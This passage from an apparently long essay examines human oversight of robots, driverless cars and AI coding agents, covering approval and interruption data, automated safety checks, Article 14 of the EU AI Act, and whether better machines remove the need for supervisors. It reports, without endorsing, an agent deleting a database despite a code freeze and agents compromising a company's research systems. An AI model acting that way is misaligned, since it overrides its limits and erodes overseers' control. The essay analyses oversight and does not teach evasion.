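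The study can't show how often agents fail, because it includes only publicly reported incidents. In 54 of the 60 cases where people saw a failure but had no time to stop it, the agent was taking the lead. That fits the argument, but those agents also tended to be newer, so autonomy is not the only difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues argue that how a company sets up an agent determines what users can see, stop and undo. A more capable model might well have respected Replit's freeze, but it would still have been able to delete the database if it made a mistake.

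### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on approvals and interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from a period when the default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent.

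Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from being in the loop towards being on the loop. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't count the times when somebody should have stepped in and didn't.

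On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, which suggests that the agent asked some questions too late or not at all.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests how well approvals work. Users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to take single actions but reject 39 percent of its plans. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands.

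| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the automated check caught 89 percent. The testers caught only 5 percent of the commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Fatigue explains part of this. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But they missed about five out of six even at the start, so reducing the number of requests would not by itself make approval reliable. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and developers may look harder at commands that could delete their work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product needs less supervision. Even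 so, the gap is large, and few studies put so many people through the same test.

Since August, Claude Code has used the automated check by default on several of its plans. The agent carries out actions that the check classifies as safe and tries another approach when the check blocks one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval. This leaves the user with the hard cases and little practice, as Bainbridge predicted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

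People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, although they may reject a plan because it is unsuitable rather than dangerous. A designer could therefore ask them to approve the plan and then only the actions that cannot be undone. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible. On that estimate, a person would review eight of every 1,000 actions. The estimate comes from a language model that judged each action with limited context, so some irreversible actions would go ahead without approval.

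### Drills, spare staff and joint tests

A company can test its staff with planted problems, as Anthropic did, and the same method would keep them in practice. A remote assistant who handles 400 requests in a shift might receive four recorded ones with known answers, including one about a school bus with its stop arms out. The drills would take about 1 percent of the shift and also measure how often assistants get such questions wrong. Takeover experiments with drivers show that practice makes people faster at a repeated task, but there is much less evidence that it prepares them for a fault they have never met.

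Companies need to plan spare capacity for a bad hour rather than an average one. A taxi company might require that no car wait more than a minute for help while 1,000 of its cars are in a blackout, then use well-established queueing mathematics to work out how many people that takes. It would still have to guess the size of the next surge and how many staff could get to work during a flood.

Testing a machine and its supervisors separately can overstate how well they work together. Suppose a robot detects 90 percent of its failures, and supervisors solve 90 percent of the problems they see in training. Multiplying these rates suggests that supervisors will resolve 81 percent of failures. But if each supervisor gets twenty calls at once during a storm and reaches only half of them in time, the figure falls to about 40 percent. For software agents, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model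 and task the same, varying how much control the user has, and checking which failures the user could have seen, stopped and undone.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these principles a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. An ordinary delivery robot or coding agent may fall outside that class. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

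- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

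The article covers envelopes, observability and directability quite well, but it is weaker on whether people will use the powers it gives them. When a coding tool asks for permission, its user can refuse any command, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous ones. The flight-planning experiment suggested that awareness of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

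These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have no agreed test of effective oversight yet. A standard that required them to measure how often their overseers catch planted errors would be much harder to meet than one that required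 a stop button.

### When the principles conflict

A machine that asks people to approve every action can leave them less protected than one that asks occasionally, because frequent requests can annoy people into turning them off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had found the requests so annoying that they wrote rules letting nearly any command run without one.

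Stopping to ask for help can also harm other people. Suppose a taxi halts in a traffic lane with the same chances of success as the robot at the kerb. With $500 at stake, help is worth $20 and costs $5. If the blocked lane costs the drivers behind it $2 a minute, a wait of nearly nine minutes, as in the invented blackout, adds about $17. The total cost is then about $22, more than the help is worth, so the taxi should go on alone. But the company doesn't pay the drivers' $17, so by its own calculation the taxi should wait.

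If moving could kill a pedestrian, the taxi should wait, however long the queue behind it grows. Usually, though, it is best for the car to get out of the lane first and ask an assistant afterwards, which it can do only if its designers have given it a way to reach the kerb without help. In the San Francisco blackout, that ability would have helped more than a faster answer from an assistant.

Keeping actions reversible can conflict with the mission's purpose. Most drones fly home when their batteries run low, which keeps them safe for another flight. Agrawal and colleagues discussed a different rule with the US Navy for finding sailors who fall overboard. If a drone that can float finds someone and no boat or other drone is near, it stays until its battery is empty, lands on the water and serves as a beacon. The operator can overrule this and order it home, for example if she sees a rescue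 boat that the drone has not detected.

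## Whether better machines end the need for people

The strongest case against keeping people available is that better machines could do everything a supervisor does. With better vision software, for example, a search drone would detect the rescue boat itself and fly home without an order. Driverless cars need help less often than they did, and software agents finish much longer jobs alone. Some machines even rescue people, and one machine might be able to free another that gets stuck. Premise 3 would then no longer be true, and companies could close their control rooms.

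### Fewer requests for help

According to Motional's letter to Senator Markey, about 90 percent of the company's remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. Its cars have since become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, and such cases now make up about 6 percent.

These figures are shares of all requests, so they don't show how often a car needs help. The table starts from an invented 100 requests per 10,000 miles in 2022 and gives two outcomes, either of which would produce Motional's 6 percent.

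| Requests per 10,000 miles | Stationary obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Now, if everything else stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Now, if the total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Requests for help have fallen by almost nine-tenths in one case and not at all in the other. A large fall is more plausible, because a car that learns to get round a parked lorry doesn't usually get worse at everything else. But the total could have stayed high if the company had moved its cars to busier streets or set them to request help more readily.

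Waymo says in its letter that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, although it treats the figures as confidential. The total number of requests can still rise as the fleet grows, so Waymo might need fewer people per car but more people overall.

The same letter reports that over their first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This record is good evidence against keeping people ready to grab the wheel at speed, since they would probably cause more crashes than they prevented. The cars still have reason to consult Waymo's assistants, who supply information and don't drive.

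The crash record is much weaker evidence against keeping assistants. Assistants and roadside crews were available throughout, so the record reflects the whole operation rather than the cars alone. Crash figures also leave out most of the trouble that assistants deal with, such as a car blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes. A more cautious car might crash less and get stuck more.

### Longer jobs without help

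The evaluation group METR measures software agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

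Nobody finishes a 27-hour job without making mistakes, so this trend is also evidence about recovery. Suppose each minute of human work is one step, and a single unrepaired error ruins the task. An agent with a one-hour horizon then leaves an unrepaired error in just over 1 percent of steps, compared with about 0.04 percent for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since 2025, but agents have clearly become much better at avoiding mistakes, repairing them, or both.

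The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that increasing the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Models found the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

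METR's time horizon doesn't show how well an agent copes with a disturbance. A task can be long because it involves a lot of routine work, and a ten-minute task can be hard because a tool starts returning false data. To measure brittleness, METR would have to rerun the same tasks with faulty tools or changed instructions and compare the horizons.

Recovery from a surprise also tends to lack the automatic check that METR's longest tasks have. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much weaker results on the work in the update that needs judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A robot with an unfamiliar fault is in a similar position to a model designing an evaluation, because no program can check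 whether its plan is good.

OpenAI's figures come from real work, where tools break and instructions change unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

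The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose an agent completes 50 percent of tidy tasks and 5 percent of messy ones. If the messy share falls from 60 to 9 percent, the overall completion rate rises from 23 to 46 percent, even though the agent is as brittle as before. Better models surely explain some of the actual increase, but OpenAI would need to report the messy tasks separately to show how much.

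The agents are also far from reliable on short tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with forecasts based on METR's trend, using the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. One forecast is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, so the internal figure is about 12 minutes. Real tasks include some that are vague or impossible, so the gap doesn't prove that the benchmark is wrong. But a company deciding whether it can do without supervisors should give more weight to the 12-minute figure, and should probably consider a success rate well above 80 percent.

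An earlier OpenAI report of the same name, from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have included some of the most confusing failures.

### Machines that rescue people

In fighter aircraft, automation sometimes recovers the plane when the pilot cannot. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and the jet may then dive into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving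 more than ten pilots.

On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out and his jet dived. His instructor noticed the trouble and knew the remedy, as premise 4 requires, and shouted at him over the radio to recover. But the instructor couldn't reach the controls, so premise 5 failed. The jet's software pulled it out of the dive.

The system succeeds partly because its designers gave it a very narrow job. It deals with one disturbance, which it can measure, and almost the same manoeuvre works every time. It also waits until the last moment, after an alert pilot would have acted, so it rarely interferes with normal flying. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also had a narrow job, but it acted repeatedly on a single false reading. Automatic rescue is therefore safest where the trouble is easy to recognise and an unnecessary rescue does little harm.

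Garmin's emergency autoland system, which American regulators first approved in 2020 for small aircraft, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops on the runway. Any passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. Its first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a twin-engined aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado.

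Two pilots were on board, and both were conscious. According to the aircraft's operator, the system engaged automatically while they were putting on oxygen masks, and they chose to leave it on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, didn't know why the pressure had failed, and had to either leave everything to the system or fly by hand. They watched as the system landed the aircraft. A more directable system might have let them handle the radio while the software flew.

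These cases show that machines can also rescue people. In a dive that leaves only a few seconds to recover, nobody on the ground could replace the software. But people are still needed when a machine is stuck. Autoland relies on controllers to keep other aircraft out of the way, and after landing, the aircraft sits on the runway with somebody inside who may need a doctor.

### A second machine as the helper

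An AI system could also take over the supervisor's job. At OpenAI, agents already do some of this work. Several teams there held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. OpenAI reported that by September attendance had fallen and one team had stopped holding them, while colleagues said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's research systems. The change could have other causes, but requests in one of the main support channels also fell, and the company knew of no other human-run channel that had received them instead.

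Watching for trouble was also one of the agents' better skills in the November figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A supervisor who misses one problem in five is not good enough to work alone, but many human supervisors would do no better on a long shift.

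A company can't train more human assistants in an afternoon, but during a blackout it could start another thousand copies of a software helper within minutes if it had enough computing power and the network still worked. That would remove most of the queue for help that left cars waiting at dark traffic lights, but the software couldn't tow a car with a flat battery.

The main worry is that the helper and the machine it helps may fail together. Suppose a robot gets stuck 100 times. A second AI model solves 90 percent of such problems in general, and a person solves 80 percent. The model looks better, but the 100 problems are not a random sample, because they are the ones that defeated the robot's software. If the model shares half of the robot's blind spots, the results change:

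| Helper | Problems left unsolved |
|---|---|
| Model with independent mistakes | 10 |
| Model that shares half the robot's blind spots | 55 |
| Person with independent mistakes | 20 |
| The same model, then the person | 11 |

Although the model is generally better at solving problems, the person is better at helping this robot. Using the model first and the person second works best, and it cuts calls to the person from 100 to 55.

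Different models do make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Buying the helper from a competitor may therefore reduce shared mistakes less than a company hopes. The study used written tests and job applications, so it didn't measure how often two robots would misread the same street.

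People's mistakes can also overlap with a machine's. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the human testers did even worse on the commands that the automated check missed than on the rest. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise. In that setting, a human helper provided little independent checking, and the machine was better at the job.

A helper's independence from the machine it helps depends more on what it can observe than on whether it is human. Two identical models make a useful pair if one has a muddy camera lens and the other can see the scene from across the street. On Deep Space 1, a simple timer with no intelligence could have caught the stalled plan. A company that wants a software helper should therefore first give it different sensors and tools from the machine's, then test it on problems that the machine has already failed to solve.

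Shared software also repeats its errors. If a human assistant misreads a school bus's signals, a colleague may still answer the next car correctly. But if a single model handles every request and misreads that kind of bus in low sun, every car that requests help in those conditions gets the same wrong answer. The company might notice the pattern sooner and correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with people.

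### Better machines in harder places

Companies often use an improvement to do more rather than to make the same work easier. Woods and his colleagues call this the law of stretched systems and credit the idea to Larry Hirschhorn, a writer on organisations. According to this law, every system operates close to its capacity, because people soon use any new capacity for faster or more demanding work.

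A delivery robot can improve in all conditions and still need more help. Suppose it calls for help once per 100 kilometres on clear pavements and 20 times in snow, so the company keeps it indoors when it snows. New software halves both rates, and the company now runs the robot all winter, with 30 percent of its distance in snow. It then calls for help about 3.4 times per 100 kilometres (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10), up from once.

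OpenAI's researchers, like the robot operators in Seoul, have more to look after now that their agents have improved, even though each agent may need them less often. On an average day in October, each researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, eleven times the earlier level, according to The Rundown AI. More than two-thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. According to the September report, people also handed over longer and higher-level tasks.

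Computing power shows the same tendency. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allotted to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the lost work. A manager might find other work for an idle assistant just as quickly.

But this "law" is a tendency that people can resist. Many lifts once had an operator who worked the doors and controls. Automatic controls ended that job, and lifts still do much the same work in the same closed shafts. A trapped passenger must still be able to reach somebody, but one engineer can serve many buildings. If a company or regulator keeps a machine's operating envelope fixed while the software improves, the need for help can shrink to almost nothing. Stretching is most likely where a company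 earns more by expanding, as a robotaxi company does with each new city.

Even without expansion, a fall in requests can overstate the saving in people's time, because software tends to remove the easy cases first. Suppose assistants handle 100 requests a day. Ninety take ten seconds each and ten take five minutes each, which makes 65 minutes of work. If better software handles all 90 easy requests, requests fall by 90 percent but the work falls by only 23 percent, to 50 minutes.

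In its September report, OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own work, with the tasks that are hardest for agents to automate taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks. The hard cases can change, though. Stationary obstacles, for example, were once a hard case for Motional. The list of cases that need assistants may keep changing as some are solved.

People would still need to make some interventions even if the machine were better than anyone at the task, because those interventions depend on authority rather than skill. Anthropic describes an incident in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer only for permission to put the fix into use.

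On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. Staff shut down the service it used for training and later brought it back with more restrictions. The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Software could have triggered the shutdown, perhaps faster. But somebody had to decide how much delay the extra safety was worth, and an agent like those that had compromised the systems was poorly suited to make that decision.

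The need for human authority justifies less staffing than it might seem to. An engineer can approve a whole class of repairs in advance, and an executive who decides whether to resume training doesn't have to watch screens overnight. This need is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for the machine. Whether that person must be available within seconds depends on how much harm the machine can do while it waits.

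### What would count against Woods

Woods argues that systems have remained brittle despite every advance that was supposed to end brittleness. His examples include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a collapse of the Texas energy system. Both were sudden failures at a system's limits, but a list of failures can't show how many systems an advance made less brittle, because it leaves out cases such as a power grid that is strained by a storm but keeps working.

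No evidence could refute his claim that every system has limits, but evidence could refute his claim that people overestimate what their systems can handle and have to improvise to cover the gaps.

If Woods is wrong, companies should be able to predict where their machines will fail. Before expanding to a new city, an operator could publish how often it expects its cars to need help in heavy rain, at festivals and during power cuts, and later publish the results. A series of accurate forecasts would count against him. Forecasts have so far tended to be too hopeful. In 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla would have at least 500 robotaxis in the Austin area by the end of the year, but in June 2026 it had 59 in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). That is only weak support for Woods, since a fleet can stay small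 for many reasons besides brittle software.

Performance should also fall only slightly under disturbances that the developers did not choose. An outside group could invent these after the software was finished, so that nobody could train for them. GPT-5.6 Sol's small losses on disturbed office work are an early sign that machines may be able to meet this standard. Waymo's cars are evidence against this, because they kept entering closed freeway lanes after each correction.

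Showing that a machine no longer needs people would take many surprises. If it handles *n* independent surprises without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30 surprises, the rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 surprises without a failure. If 500 cars stalled in the same blackout, that would count as one surprise.

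A delivery company could test Woods's claim most directly by sending all calls for help from half its robots to software for a year, leaving supervisors in charge of the other half, and counting every time a passer-by, shopkeeper or firefighter had to move a robot. Woods would predict more abandoned meals and more help from strangers in the unsupervised half, especially during storms and festivals. If the two halves did equally well, his claim would be wrong about those robots, even though they would still have limits.
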